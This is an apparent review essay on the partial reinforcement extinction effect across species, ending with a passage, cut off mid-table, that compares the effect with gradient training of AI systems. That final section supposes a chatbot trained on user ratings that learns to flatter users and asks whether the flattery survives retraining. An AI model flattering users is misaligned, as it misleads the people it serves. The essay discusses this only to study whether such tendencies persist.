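Changing the learning rates doesn't help much. Rescorla and Wagner allowed learning to be slower on unrewarded trials. If the rate is 0.1 on those trials and 0.2 on rewarded ones, V settles at about 0.67 under half-rewarded training. Extinction then takes 22 trials after continuous reinforcement and 19 after partial reinforcement. Both animals last longer than they did with equal rates, but the partially rewarded one still wrongly stops first. This happens whatever the two rates are, because the partially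 rewarded animal always starts extinction with a lower V and both animals lose the same fraction of V on each trial.

The half-rewarded animal would outlast the other animal in the original example only if it lost less than about 14 percent of V on each trial, instead of 20 percent. The rule doesn't allow this, because under it training changes nothing in an animal except V.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

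The claim that partial reinforcement makes a response stronger could mean that the animal responds more during training, that its responding falls by a smaller fraction from one extinction session to the next, or that it makes more responses in total before it stops. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose one rat has earned a pellet for every press. It makes 400 presses in its first session of extinction, and the number halves with each session after that. Another rat, trained on partial reinforcement, makes only 160 presses in its first session, but the number falls by a quarter with each later session.

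| Session of extinction | Presses after continuous reinforcement | Presses after partial reinforcement | Share of first session, continuous | Share of first session, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 160 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 25% | 56% |
| 4 | 50 | 68 | 13% | 42% |
| 5 | 25 | 51 | 6% | 32% |
| 6 | 13 | 38 | 3% | 24% |

The partially rewarded rat's responding declines proportionally more slowly, which most psychologists would call greater resistance to extinction. But if the sessions continue until both rats stop, it makes about 640 presses in total and the other rat about 800. An experimenter who ran only three sessions would see the partially rewarded rat press less in each. If the measure is instead how many sessions pass before a rat gives up, the result depends on the cutoff. The partially rewarded rat is first to fall below 100 presses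 in a session, in session 3 rather than session 4, but last to fall below 50, in session 6 rather than session 5.

Two of Skinner's rats had worked for weeks on schedules that gave them a pellet only about every 6 or 12 minutes, and they were pressing slowly by the time the food stopped. In the first hour of extinction, each pressed less than a rat that had been on continuous reinforcement. Over a longer period, they pressed much more, because their rate hardly dropped.

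A recent disagreement about mice is also partly about how much the animals responded before extinction. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* discusses an earlier study that reported the effect in mice. In that study, the continuously rewarded mice were responding more than the partially rewarded mice when extinction began. Their responding then fell further, but it never dropped below that of the partially rewarded mice. Part of the steeper fall may reflect the higher starting point. This criticism does not apply to every experiment, since Anselme and Güntürkün note that the effect also occurs when both groups respond equally before extinction.

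Dividing by the starting rate corrects for unequal starts, but it can also reverse the result. In 1988, the psychologist John Nevin reanalyzed experiments in which animals could respond at any time, and measured how steeply responding fell relative to its starting rate. By this measure, responding was often more persistent after continuous reinforcement than after partial reinforcement.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one response. In a 1945 experiment by Mowrer and Jones, rats that had earned a pellet for every press made about 130 presses in extinction, while rats that had needed four presses per pellet made about 270. But the second group may have learned to make four presses as a single action. Counted that way, they made fewer than 70 responses and gave up sooner than the first group.

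A related measure is the number of expected reinforcers that fail to arrive. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes this as one way researchers have explained the effect. Suppose a rat that used to earn a pellet on every tenth press makes 300 presses before stopping, and a rat that earned one on every press makes 100. The first rat has missed about 30 pellets and the second has missed 100. Given how often each rat expected food, the first stopped after less evidence that anything had changed.

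Which of these measures is best depends on the purpose. A therapist who wants a child to stop hitting himself cares about the total number of blows. Someone testing the Rescorla-Wagner rule cares more about the proportional decline, because the rule predicts it will be the same for both groups.

### Where the effect is weak, absent or reversed

Anselme and Güntürkün call the effect robust. It is common when researchers train separate groups of rats to press a lever or run down an alley, but it took longer to establish in Pavlovian conditioning. In a 1967 doctoral thesis, Hilton described it as very easy to replicate when animals had to do something to earn food. The few researchers who had tried to show it in animals with Pavlovian methods had found this extremely difficult, even though Humphreys had used a Pavlovian method with people.

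Later work with rats has been more successful. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* (Chan and Harris, 2019) reports four experiments in which the proportion of training trials that ended in food predicted how many trials extinction took. *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* (Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb) also describes slower extinction after inconsistent reinforcement.

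Mice given similar training did not show the effect. In one experiment in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, 15 mice heard a sound that lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended in a sugar pellet. For another 16, the sound lasted 10 seconds on average and ended in a pellet half the time. Both groups therefore got the same amount of food per second of sound, and both stopped responding to the sound at about the same rate when the pellets ended. The mice had still noticed how reliable the sound was. Just after it ended without a pellet, those used to getting one every time searched the food cup more than the others did, but only in the first session of extinction.

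A second experiment, in which each of 16 mice learned about both kinds of signal, gave the same result. The statistical evidence against an effect was only modest in both experiments. Other researchers have found the effect in mice that ran down an alley for food or froze at a signal for shock, but they did not equate the rate of reinforcement, so it is unclear whether the results differed because of the task or the rate.

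Training the same animal with both continuous and partial reinforcement often weakens the effect, and sometimes reverses it. In 2002, Papini, Thomas and McVicar found both the usual effect and its reversal in pigeons trained on widely spaced trials. When separate groups learned under continuous and partial reinforcement, the partially reinforced birds kept responding longer after the food stopped. When each bird learned that one signal always meant food and another meant food only sometimes, responding to the partially reinforced signal declined faster. What an animal learns about one signal may carry over to the other. A pigeon that has often gone unrewarded after one signal may be less surprised when food stops following the other. This could explain why the difference disappears, but it doesn't by itself explain why it reverses.

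In some species, the effect depends on the time between trials. Toads will run down an alley to sit in water, which they absorb through their skin. *Avian Emotions* (Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta, 2019) reports that toads show the effect when trials are 15 seconds apart but not when they are 300 seconds apart. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* (Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment with one trial a day, in which the effect reversed. Toads that found water every time learned faster and kept running longer in extinction than toads that found it only sometimes. Both groups absorbed similar amounts of water when it was available, so the amount absorbed did not explain the difference.

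Muzio and colleagues gave eight toads pure water on each of 22 daily trials. Another eight got pure water on half the days and, on the other days, slightly salty water that neither hydrated nor dehydrated them. During ten days of extinction, the two groups ran about equally fast, but the toads that had always found pure water made more of the sideways rubbing movements that go with absorbing water. Partial reinforcement therefore appeared to reduce persistence when measured by rubbing, but to make no difference when measured by running.

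When trials are widely spaced, toads follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule more closely than rats do. They also persist longer after large rewards than after small ones, as the rule predicts, whereas rats tend to do the opposite. Muzio and colleagues think that a toad's running depends mainly on how often and how well it was rewarded, while a rat also forms an expectation that can be disappointed.

Pigeons and quail show the effect even with one trial a day, according to Papini and colleagues. In one experiment they review, some pigeons ran down an alley for a large reward that was there only half the time. Two other groups always found the large reward, one matched to the partially rewarded birds on number of trials and the other on number of rewards. The partially rewarded birds kept running longer than both groups after the rewards stopped, so neither difference alone explains the effect. Humphreys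 had addressed the same problem with his resting students. Pigeons that always found a small reward stopped sooner than those that always found a large one. Pigeons therefore resemble toads in their response to reward size and rats in their response to partial reinforcement, so a species that shows one of these effects need not show the other.

*Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) reports experiments in which rats learned that a signal meant food, either on every trial or only on some. Partial reinforcement added less persistence when extinction began after a delay. The proposed explanation is that rats find unrewarded trials harder to remember as time passes, including those from training. This forgetting would also help explain spontaneous recovery.

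This explanation connects the two findings neatly, but some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. If rats forget that the signal sometimes failed, they should respond to it more after the delay. Rescorla found such an increase in 2007, but the newer experiments showed none. The explanation therefore works only if forgetting those trials affects how fast responding declines but not how much the rats respond at first.

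### People choosing between two buttons

Partial reinforcement has often reduced performance in workplaces, although textbooks often recommend it to make good behavior last. In one study, tree planters were less productive when they earned bonuses only some of the time, even when those bonuses paid more on average. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), Hochman and Erev tested whether the gain in persistence makes up for the negative effect of partial reinforcement during training.

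In their first experiment, 24 students chose between two unmarked buttons 200 times for small amounts of money. One button always paid 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the second button paid an average of 9. For some students it paid exactly 9 every time, and for the others it paid 17 half the time and 1 the rest. The average was the same for both groups, whereas in most animal experiments partial reinforcement also means less food. For the last 100 choices, the second button paid only 1 point.

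| Share of choices for the button that was better at first | Same payoff every time | Varying payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 choices | 92% | 68% |
| Last 100 choices | 3% | 6% |
| All 200 choices | 48% | 36% |

Partial reinforcement doubled how often the students chose the button in extinction, but only from 3 to 6 percent. During training, it reduced how often they chose the button by 24 percentage points. Reporting only the doubling would make partial reinforcement look like a success, even though the students chose the button less often overall.

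In a second experiment, with 49 students, Hochman and Erev varied how much the other button paid. When it paid 5 points, partial reinforcement again reduced total choices of the promoted button, from 50 to 34 percent. When it paid 2 points, partial reinforcement increased them, from 51 to 58 percent. With such a poor alternative, the students had less reason to leave the varying button during training, and they were slower to leave it in extinction. The pattern was similar in a further experiment, in which the payoffs had a 5 percent chance of switching between training and extinction after each choice.

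Hochman and Erev had predicted the reversal from the results of the first experiment. They assumed that people look at the last few outcomes, recall earlier occasions that followed the same sequence, and choose the button that did better on those occasions. This model fitted best with sequences of four outcomes. A student whose button always paid 9 had never seen four bad payoffs in a row before extinction. A student whose button paid varying amounts would have seen such a run about six times in 100 choices, sometimes followed by a payoff of 17. A standard model that tracks a running average for each button fitted the first experiment slightly better, but it did not predict that partial reinforcement would increase total choices when the alternative was poor.

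The students' persistence may have been small partly because of the task. After each choice, the screen showed how many points each button would have given, so a student who had abandoned the varying button could still see that it was giving 1 point every time. A rat has to press the lever to find out whether it works. The button also still gave points during extinction, and the students had a better option beside it, whereas a rat in a bare chamber has little else to do. The student experiments are therefore a better guide to situations where people have alternatives and can see how they are doing than to the lever-pressing experiments. Tree planters, for example, can always slow down, which becomes more attractive as the work gets harder.

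## Explanations of the partial reinforcement effect

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite of the partial reinforcement effect, so psychologists have had to assume that training teaches an animal something besides how strongly to expect a reward. They disagree about what that is. The animal could be learning what the situation is like while rewards still come, how to react to disappointment, what tends to follow a failure, how long rewards take to arrive, or how much reward its surroundings offer.

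### Noticing that the rewards have stopped

The oldest explanation is that partial reinforcement makes it harder to notice when the rewards have stopped. A rat that has found food on every run can tell after one or two empty runs that something has changed, but a rat that has found food on half its runs has already had many empty ones. Mowrer and Jones argued this in 1945, and their theory also explains why large rewards can speed up extinction.

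Bayes' rule shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a rat starts with a belief that there is a 10 percent chance the food has stopped for good. If food came on 95 percent of trials before, a single empty trial raises that chance to 69 percent. If food came on half the trials, an empty trial is only twice as likely when the food has stopped as when it hasn't, so the rat needs four in a row to reach 64 percent. If food came on one trial in four, it needs eight in a row to pass 50 percent.

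Gershman and colleagues mention a simulation of this kind by Redish and colleagues. The simulated animal used the time since its last reward to tell training from extinction, and it showed the partial reinforcement effect. Gershman and colleagues themselves predict that if partial reinforcement leads an animal to treat training and extinction as a single situation, the unrewarded trials should change the original memory instead of creating a new one. The response should then be less likely to return after a delay or a free reward.

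The classic test of discrimination theory dates from 1962, when John Theios and Herbert Jenkins each put a block of continuous reinforcement between partial training and extinction. Because their animals went into extinction straight from a run of rewarded trials, the change should have been about as obvious to them as to animals that had received only continuous reinforcement, but they still persisted longer. Theios reported this result in *The partial reinforcement effect sustained through blocks of continuous reinforcement*.

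The effect can survive even repeated extinction and retraining. In *Perseveration of the partial reinforcement effect in extinction with rats*, Calef, Choban and colleagues trained ten rats to run down an alley with partial reinforcement and ten with continuous reinforcement. All the rats then went through extinction three times, with a stage of continuous reinforcement after each of the first two. The difference between the groups lasted through two phases of extinction and two stages of continuous reinforcement, even though both groups had received the same treatment since the first extinction began.

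Discrimination theory can accommodate these results if an animal compares extinction with its whole training history, not just the last few trials. A rat that once found food after a string of empty runs has a reason to keep running, even if food has been reliable lately. But this changes the theory considerably, because persistence then depends on what the rat remembers about unrewarded runs, and much less on how similar extinction is to the trials just before it.

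If partial reinforcement is hard to tell from no reinforcement, the order of training should not matter. Rats that first meet a signal without food should be slower to notice when food starts to follow it some of the time than when food starts to follow it every time. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Chan's thesis from the University of Sydney, found that earlier exposure to the signal without food had no effect on how fast rats learned under either schedule. This is weaker evidence than the 1962 experiments, because a rat may need only a single pellet to notice that things have changed, but can learn much less from a single missing pellet.

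### Frustration and memory as signals to continue

The American psychologist Abram Amsel thought that partially rewarded animals learn to keep going when they are frustrated. In his theory, a rat has to expect food before its absence can frustrate it. Once a partially rewarded rat expects food, a run without food frustrates it, and some of the frustration lasts into the next run. Because that run sometimes ends in food, the rat learns to treat frustration as a signal to run. A continuously rewarded rat first feels frustrated in the alley when extinction begins, so it has not learned to keep running when frustrated.

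Amsel had independent evidence that missing food energizes rats. In a 1952 experiment, Amsel and Roussel had rats run down one alley to a food box and then down a second alley to another. When the first box was empty, the rats ran faster in the second alley. The theory also partly answers the complaint that frustration can explain any result. Whether frustration keeps an animal going or drives it away depends on what has followed frustration in the past, which an experimenter can control.

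John Capaldi, another American psychologist, proposed a similar theory in the 1960s, based on memory instead of emotion. If a rat finds no food on two trials and then finds food on the third, it remembers two failures in a row when it gets the food. That memory becomes a signal to continue, like a tone that precedes food. During extinction, the rat has the same memory after two runs without food, and because it has found food in that state before, it runs again.

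On this theory, the order of the trials matters as well as the percentage that end in food. Suppose three rats each get six trials a day, with food on three trials, and start each day with no memory of the day before.

| Order of runs each day | Failures in a row that the rat remembers when it finds food | What it has learned about failures |
|---|---|---|
| N-R-N-R-N-R | One, on all three rewarded runs | Continue after one |
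| N-N-N-R-R-R | Three, on the first rewarded run | Continue after three |
| R-R-R-N-N-N | None | Nothing that favors continuing |

In extinction, the second rat should last longest, because it has found food while remembering three failures and must have a fourth empty run before it remembers more than that. The third rat should give up about as quickly as a rat that always found food, although half its runs were empty. An irregular schedule contains a mixture of these sequences. If food comes on a random half of the trials, one reward in 16 follows at least four failures in a row. The model that Hochman and Erev fitted to students' choices between two buttons works in much the same way, since it assumes that people recall what happened after similar sequences.

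Rats seem to be sensitive to the order of rewarded and unrewarded trials. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* cites work by the psychologist Justin Harris in which the sequence of trials during partial reinforcement affected later extinction. A theory based only on the percentage of rewarded trials, or on their average spacing, would not predict this. Older experiments also need careful interpretation, because lengthening partial training adds rewards, failures and switches from failure to reward all at once.

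Amsel's and Capaldi's theories can both explain why persistence survives a block of continuous reinforcement. A rat that finds food on every run has no failures to remember or be frustrated by, so the block leaves whatever it learned about failure and frustration intact. Calef's results are harder to explain. During extinction, each failure led only to more failures, which should have weakened failure as a signal to continue. When the food came back, both groups found it after a long run of failures, so they should have learned the same thing. They still behaved differently, though the experiment had only ten rats in each group.

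The two theories differ over how long the effect of a failure can last. Papini and colleagues point out that when trials are seconds or a few minutes apart, a trace of the last outcome can carry over into the next trial, so explaining the effect doesn't require assuming any emotion. Such a trace is unlikely to last a day. The toads showed the effect only when trials were close together, which fits a theory based on short-lived traces. The pigeons and quail showed it with one trial a day, which fits Amsel's theory better, because the alley itself can make a bird anticipate frustration. Capaldi's theory can also explain the bird results if returning to the alley reminds the birds of the previous day's failure. That may be true, but it removes the main difference between the two theories.

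Robert Rescorla published an experiment in 1999 that is a problem for both the frustration and memory explanations. He trained pigeons with several signals mixed together in the same session, some always followed by food and others only sometimes. A pigeon would often have met an always-rewarded signal just after a failure on another signal, while it was still frustrated or still remembered the failure, and then got food. It should therefore have learned to keep responding after failures, whichever signal was on. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) explain in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* that frustration and memory should then have sustained responding to both kinds of signal in extinction. Instead, the pigeons' responding declined more slowly for the signals that had only sometimes been followed by food.

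Other researchers have since found the same result several times in rats, although training the same animal under both schedules can also weaken or reverse the partial reinforcement effect. When the result does occur, the persistence must be tied in some way to the signal. Either theory could allow for this by assuming that the animal learns about the failure and the signal together, so that a failure on the red light is a different cue from a failure on the green one. Neither theory originally made that assumption.

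### Counting missed rewards

In 2000, the psychologists Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed that an animal in a conditioning experiment records the times between rewards and makes decisions by comparing them, rather than forming associations of varying strength. In Gottlieb's example, the animal estimates one reward per 30 seconds with the signal on and one per 900 seconds for the background. It starts responding to the signal when the ratio of these rates, here 30, is above a threshold. If the experimenter leaves out half the rewards, then by the time the animal has received the same number of rewards, both estimated rates are half as high and the ratio is still 30. Partial reinforcement should therefore not change how many rewards an animal needs in order to learn.

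The rule for extinction is similar. The animal stops responding when

(time in the signal since the last reward) / (usual time in the signal per reward) > threshold

Suppose the signal lasts ten seconds and the threshold is 6. If food used to come on every trial, the usual wait was ten seconds, so the animal stops after 60 seconds of the signal, or about six trials. If food used to come on one trial in four, the usual wait was 40 seconds, so the animal stops after 240 seconds, or about 24 trials. The partially rewarded animal goes through four times as many trials, but both animals stop after missing six expected rewards. On this account the effect is no longer a paradox, because neither animal persists longer than its experience justifies.

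Researchers can test the theory by changing the length of the signal. If one signal lasts 30 seconds and always ends in food, and another lasts ten seconds and ends in food a third of the time, the animal waits an average of 30 seconds per reward in both cases, so the theory predicts no partial reinforcement effect. *A partial reinforcement extinction effect despite equal rates of reinforcement* (Haselgrove, Aydin and Pearce, 2004) reports four experiments with rats in which the effect still appeared when signals that brought food on every trial and signals that brought it on half the trials did so at the same rate per second.

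Chan and Harris did this with a wider range of schedules, also in four experiments.

| Experiment | More reliable signal | Less reliable signal | Usual wait in the signal per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30 seconds, food on every trial | 10 seconds, food on 33% of trials | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 50 seconds, food on every trial | 10 seconds, food on 20% of trials | 50 seconds |
| 4 | 20 seconds, food on 66% of trials | 10 seconds, food on 33% of trials | 30 seconds |

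In the first experiment each rat learned about both signals, and in the second each learned about only one. Responding to the less reliable signal lasted longer in all four experiments. Chan and Harris also fitted a curve to each rat's responding to estimate when it began to decline. Rats that had received food on 33 percent of trials took about three times as many trials to reach that point as rats that had received it on every trial, and rats that had received it on 20 percent took about five times as many.

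These numbers almost exactly match the calculation based on missed rewards, except that the rats seem to have counted trials instead of seconds. But matching the rates in training is not enough to show that they counted trials. If a rat also gets 30-second signals in extinction, it accumulates three times as much waiting time per trial as a rat that gets ten-second signals, so Gallistel and Gibbon would also expect it to stop in a third as many trials. To tell whether rats count trials or seconds, researchers have to vary the number and the length of the extinction trials independently.

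In 2014, Bouton, Woods and Todd tested whether the effect in rats depends on time or on trials. Their first experiment equated how long the rats expected to wait for food in the signal and still found the partial reinforcement effect. In their second, time and trials added up at different rates during extinction. Partially rewarded rats still persisted longer when responding was plotted against the number of expected waiting times that had passed, but the difference between the groups disappeared when it was plotted against the number of rewards the rats should have expected from counting trials. In a more direct test, Chan's thesis found that giving partially rewarded rats more extinction trials eliminated their extra persistence, but lengthening the trials without adding more did not.

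This makes sense if an animal can only tell that a reward is missing once the trial is over. While a signal of uncertain length is still on, food could still come. When the signal ends without food, the animal has experienced one clear omission, whether it waited 10 seconds or 30.

However, in three experiments reported in *Pavlovian conditioning under partial reinforcement*, Harris and Bouton (2020) found that how much rats responded during training depended on the total time they had spent with the signal without food, not on the number of unrewarded trials. It also made no difference whether this exposure came one minute or four minutes before each rewarded trial. So rats seem to rely on time when learning to respond and on the number of trials when they stop. The role of time in learning is disputed, though, because Gottlieb's experiments on the start of responding mostly favored associative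 theories over the accumulation of time.

Chan also found that the effect can appear without complete extinction. When food kept coming but at a much lower rate than in training, partially rewarded rats still persisted longer. Chan concluded that rats learn both what to expect from a trial and how long food should take to arrive, which neither a pure counting theory nor a pure timing theory explains.

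### Behavioral momentum

John Nevin's theory starts with steady behavior, such as a pigeon pecking a lit key for grain. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare such behavior to a moving object, with the rate of responding as its velocity and resistance to change as its mass. The rate of pecking depends mainly on how pecking is related to food, while its resistance to disruption depends mainly on how much food the pigeon gets while the key is lit, including any food it didn't earn by pecking.

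Taken by itself, this predicts the opposite of the partial reinforcement effect, because continuous reinforcement usually provides more food and should therefore give behavior more mass. Nevin's answer, as Hochman and Erev summarize it, is that two effects compete. A lower rate of reward makes behavior weaker, but it also makes the change to extinction less noticeable. A common form of the theory expresses this as

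log(responding now / responding before extinction) = −t(c + dr) / √r

Here t is the number of extinction sessions and r is the number of rewards per hour during training. The constant c represents the effect of breaking the link between responding and reward, and d represents how much each missing reward changes the situation. The equation divides the disruption by the mass, which is the square root of r.

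Suppose c is 1, d is 0.01 and the logarithm is to base 10. One pigeon has had 900 rewards an hour and another 100.

| Responding after three sessions, as a share of the original rate | 900 rewards an hour | 100 rewards an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards stop | 10% | 25% |
| Same disruption, but no reward goes missing (d = 0) | 79% | 50% |

In the first row, the bird with fewer rewards persists longer because the other bird notices the change much more. The second row describes a disruption such as feeding the birds before the session, which makes them less hungry without removing any rewards. In this case, the bird that has had more rewards is harder to disrupt. Experiments with pigeons often find this, and the theories of Amsel and Capaldi do little to explain it.

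The theory also explains a result that Seitz and colleagues describe. In 1985, Nevin put pigeons through repeated cycles of training and extinction with two keys, one that reinforced every peck and another that reinforced a peck about every 30 seconds. He found a small partial reinforcement effect over the first few days, but it had reversed after 75 days or more. One would expect this reversal if the change to extinction had become so familiar that it no longer disrupted either response, leaving only the difference in mass.

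Momentum theory has more trouble with experiments that control the rate of reward. When two signals provide food at the same rate, they have the same r, so the equation predicts equal persistence, but Haselgrove and colleagues and Chan and Harris found a difference. The theory also predicts that changing r will usually change persistence. Harris and colleagues gave rats one pellet per trial after one signal and two pellets after another. This doubled the rate of food but made no reliable difference to extinction in either of two experiments. The same rats persisted longer with a signal that was followed by food on only half its trials. These experiments used brief signals and gave food regardless of what the rat did, whereas Nevin was mainly trying to explain steady responding. Momentum theory may be right about what makes an ongoing activity hard to disrupt and still not explain the effect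 that Humphreys found.

### Results from mice

Two sets of experiments with mice conflict with the rat results. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, mice gave up equally fast on signals that had brought food every time and those that had brought it half the time, when the food per second of signal was the same. Gallistel and Gibbon's rule predicts this, because the usual wait was 20 seconds for both signals and the extinction trials were equally long. If the mice had been counting trials, they should have taken about twice as long to give up on the half-rewarded signal.

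In two further experiments, the mice learned that each of two signals meant a pellet and then got both signals together. This led them to expect more food than came, and they later responded less to one of the signals on its own. This decline, too, was about the same whether food had originally followed the signals always or half the time. The reliability of the signals therefore didn't affect either way the mice learned that they were getting less than they expected.

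The species may differ, but the mouse experiments could also have missed an effect. The experimenters chose groups of about 16 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. In the two extinction experiments, the data favored no effect over an effect by factors of only about two and three. The experimenters also kept giving the mice food after other signals throughout extinction, to keep them interested in the food cup and to make them tell the signals apart. This may have made the loss of food after one signal less noticeable.

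The contrast between half and full reinforcement was milder than most of those Chan and Harris used, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Haselgrove and colleagues and Harris and colleagues both found the effect in rats given food on half the trials. The mice had learned which signals were reliable, so knowing a signal's reliability may not be enough to produce persistence.

Cazares, in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, studied fear in the same strain of mouse. For two days, some mice heard three tones a day, each with a shock, while others heard six tones a day, three of them with a shock. Over the next three days, all the mice heard 12 tones a day without shock, in a different chamber. The two groups lost their fear at the same rate. Doubling the number of training trials didn't change this, and neither did adding a session of tones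 without shocks in the middle of training. Cazares also tried weaker shocks and a group that got a shock with only one tone in ten. If mice counted missed shocks, that group should have needed about ten times as many tones to stop freezing as the mice that got a shock with every tone.

Equal shock rates can't explain these results, because the tones in the main experiment were equally long for both groups and the partially reinforced mice had received half as many shocks per second of tone. Timing and counting theories both predict that these mice would stay afraid longer. The change of chamber may have mattered, because it made extinction different from training for every mouse. But Seitz and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Boughner and Papini in which the partial reinforcement effect occurred despite a change of surroundings.

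All the groups of mice in the main experiment froze more 30 days after extinction than two days after it, whatever their training schedule. This doesn't support Gershman and colleagues' prediction that partial reinforcement should reduce the return of fear. But the experiment is not a good test of that prediction, which was meant for animals whose extinction is slower after partial reinforcement, because these mice showed no sign of slower extinction.

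Other evidence about fear is mixed. Hilton (1967), in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, trained rats to fear a signal and measured their fear by how much they stopped pressing a bar. The rats stayed afraid longer after intermittent shocks. According to Cazares, some later rodent studies agreed, while others found little effect or faster extinction. Cazares also reports that studies of people have consistently found slower extinction. Other experiments have found the effect in mice. The mixed results in mice are a good reason not to assume that the effect is universal, but they don't explain away the effect in rats.

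### Learning about unrewarded trials

Seitz and colleagues propose that partially rewarded animals keep responding for longer in extinction because they have already done part of the learning that extinction requires. In their theory, food strengthens a tendency to respond to a signal, and a response that brings no food strengthens a separate tendency not to respond. The second tendency grows quickly at first and then more slowly. A continuously rewarded animal starts extinction without this tendency and so develops it quickly, while a partially rewarded animal already has a good deal of it, so each further unrewarded response adds little.

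The theory makes the unusual prediction that an unrewarded trial should produce persistence only if the animal can respond on it. Seitz and colleagues tested this with four pigeons that pecked a white circle on a screen while one of four colored rectangles was visible. Food was available on every trial with two reliable colors and on about a quarter of trials with two unreliable ones. For one of the unreliable colors, the circle was missing whenever food was unavailable, so the pigeons never pecked it on a trial without food. After 12 days of training, the pigeons had six days of extinction, during which the circle was always present and one of the reliable colors continued to bring food.

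Relative to the first day of extinction, the pigeons stopped responding more slowly to the ordinary unreliable color than to the reliable one. They stopped responding to the unreliable color whose circle had disappeared about as fast as to the reliable one. Amsel and Capaldi would have expected both unreliable colors to produce persistence, because the pigeons sometimes saw each color and got no food.

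The result is suggestive, but the comparison with the first day is a problem. On that day, the pigeons pecked unusually often at the reliable color and at the one whose circle used to disappear, but not at the ordinary unreliable color. Their later pecking at the first two colors therefore looked low by comparison, and Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the effect came from this first-day difference. Time spent eating may partly explain the difference. Each peck on a rewarded trial had brought three seconds of access to grain, which left less time for pecking, and the ordinary unreliable color was the only one at which the birds had already had many chances to peck without stopping to eat. The trials without the circle could also have looked like a different situation to the birds.

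Smaller steps also don't necessarily mean slower extinction. Suppose the tendency to respond is 1 for two signals. Inhibition starts at 0 for one and 0.5 for the other, and each failure moves it a fifth of the way toward 1. Responding is the tendency to respond minus inhibition, so it falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 for the first signal, and from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.32 for the second. The steps are smaller for the second signal, but responding falls by the same proportion for both, as it does under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The simulation by Seitz and colleagues does produce the partial reinforcement effect, so the effect must depend on other features of their model. One possibility is that inhibition grows only when the animal responds, so an animal that responds less also learns to stop more slowly. But the real pigeons learned to peck at similar rates for all the colors. The model also implies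 that responding under partial reinforcement will eventually disappear even while rewards continue, and Seitz and colleagues agree that this doesn't happen.

Harris and colleagues provide better evidence that unrewarded trials matter in themselves. They trained rats with a signal, A, that sometimes came alone and sometimes with a second signal, X. For some rats, food always followed A alone but only sometimes followed the combination. In extinction, these rats kept responding to the combination for longer than to A alone. For other rats, food always followed the combination but only sometimes followed A alone. These rats stopped responding to both equally fast.

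The results make sense if rats attach what they learn about failures to the signals present when the failures happen. When failures happened only in the presence of X, the rats had no reason to persist with A alone. When failures happened with A alone, what the rats learned about A also applied to the combination, because A was part of it. This also explains how one animal can persist with one signal and not with another in the same session, which the frustration and memory theories had difficulty explaining in their original forms. If rats only counted how many trials each arrangement took to bring food, they should have kept responding longer to the unreliable arrangement in both cases.

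The evidence from rats therefore favors theories in which an unrewarded trial during training teaches the animal something specific and lasting about the signal presented on that trial. Capaldi's theory fits best, if the memory of an unrewarded trial includes its signal. The experiments don't yet show whether rats learn that food can follow such a trial, how many unrewarded trials to expect before the next reward, or something about withholding a response.

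## The analogy with gradient training, premise by premise

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on ratings from its users, and the chatbot has come to flatter them. The company then changes the rewards so that flattery no longer pays. If networks learn as rats do, the flattery should become rarer, but some of the learning behind it should survive and may bring it back later. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

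1. A trained disposition is like a conditioned response.
2. Training that stops rewarding a disposition is like extinction.
3. The animal effects come from features of learning that networks share.

If all three premises hold, dispositions that training no longer rewards should fade from behavior without being erased, and sometimes return. This could also happen for reasons unrelated to animals, so a weak premise makes the animal experiments weaker evidence for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

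### Dispositions and conditioned responses

Some behavior analysts see a close relationship between animal learning and AI training. A 2025 post on a blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI) notes that the designers of autonomous AI deliberately imitated reinforcement in living things. Living things and AI systems both change their behavior according to its consequences, and researchers measure the behavior of both by how often it appears in a given situation.

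In *How LLMs Might Think*, the philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) take the comparison further. They argue that if language models think at all, they think only by association. Their test for an association is that reasons can't change it. Someone who vomited after eating poisoned fish may still feel sick at the smell of fish after learning that the poison was to blame. This reaction can be changed only by extinction or by counterconditioning, which gives the smell an opposite value.

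Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training changes language models in just these two ways. They imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which therefore always continues "sleep" with "furiously". After further training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the model writes "peacefully" instead. They call this extinction. Their example of counterconditioning is a model that stops giving rude answers after human raters give those answers low scores.

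The Wikipedia example isn't quite extinction, though. In Pavlov's procedure no food follows the metronome, whereas in a text some other word always follows "sleep". Training makes that word more likely at the expense of "furiously", which is closer to reinforcing a replacement response. The example also assumes that extinction weakens the original association, which animal researchers disagree about.

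A sentence in the prompt can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues find this the hardest case to classify, although they conclude that it isn't a rational way of changing the model's associations. Nobody can tell a rat that the food has stopped, so an instruction not to flatter has no counterpart in the animal experiments. The first premise is therefore a reasonable description of behavior, but it doesn't show that a disposition and a conditioned response come from the same kind of learning.

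### Three ways to stop rewarding a behavior

"No longer rewarded" can mean three different things in gradient training, and they have different effects.

| What happens in training | Closest animal case | Expected direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| The situation no longer occurs | Disuse | None |
| The behavior occurs but earns no more than its alternatives | Pressing a lever that gives no food | None on average |
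| An alternative earns more | Extinction while a replacement response earns food | The behavior declines |

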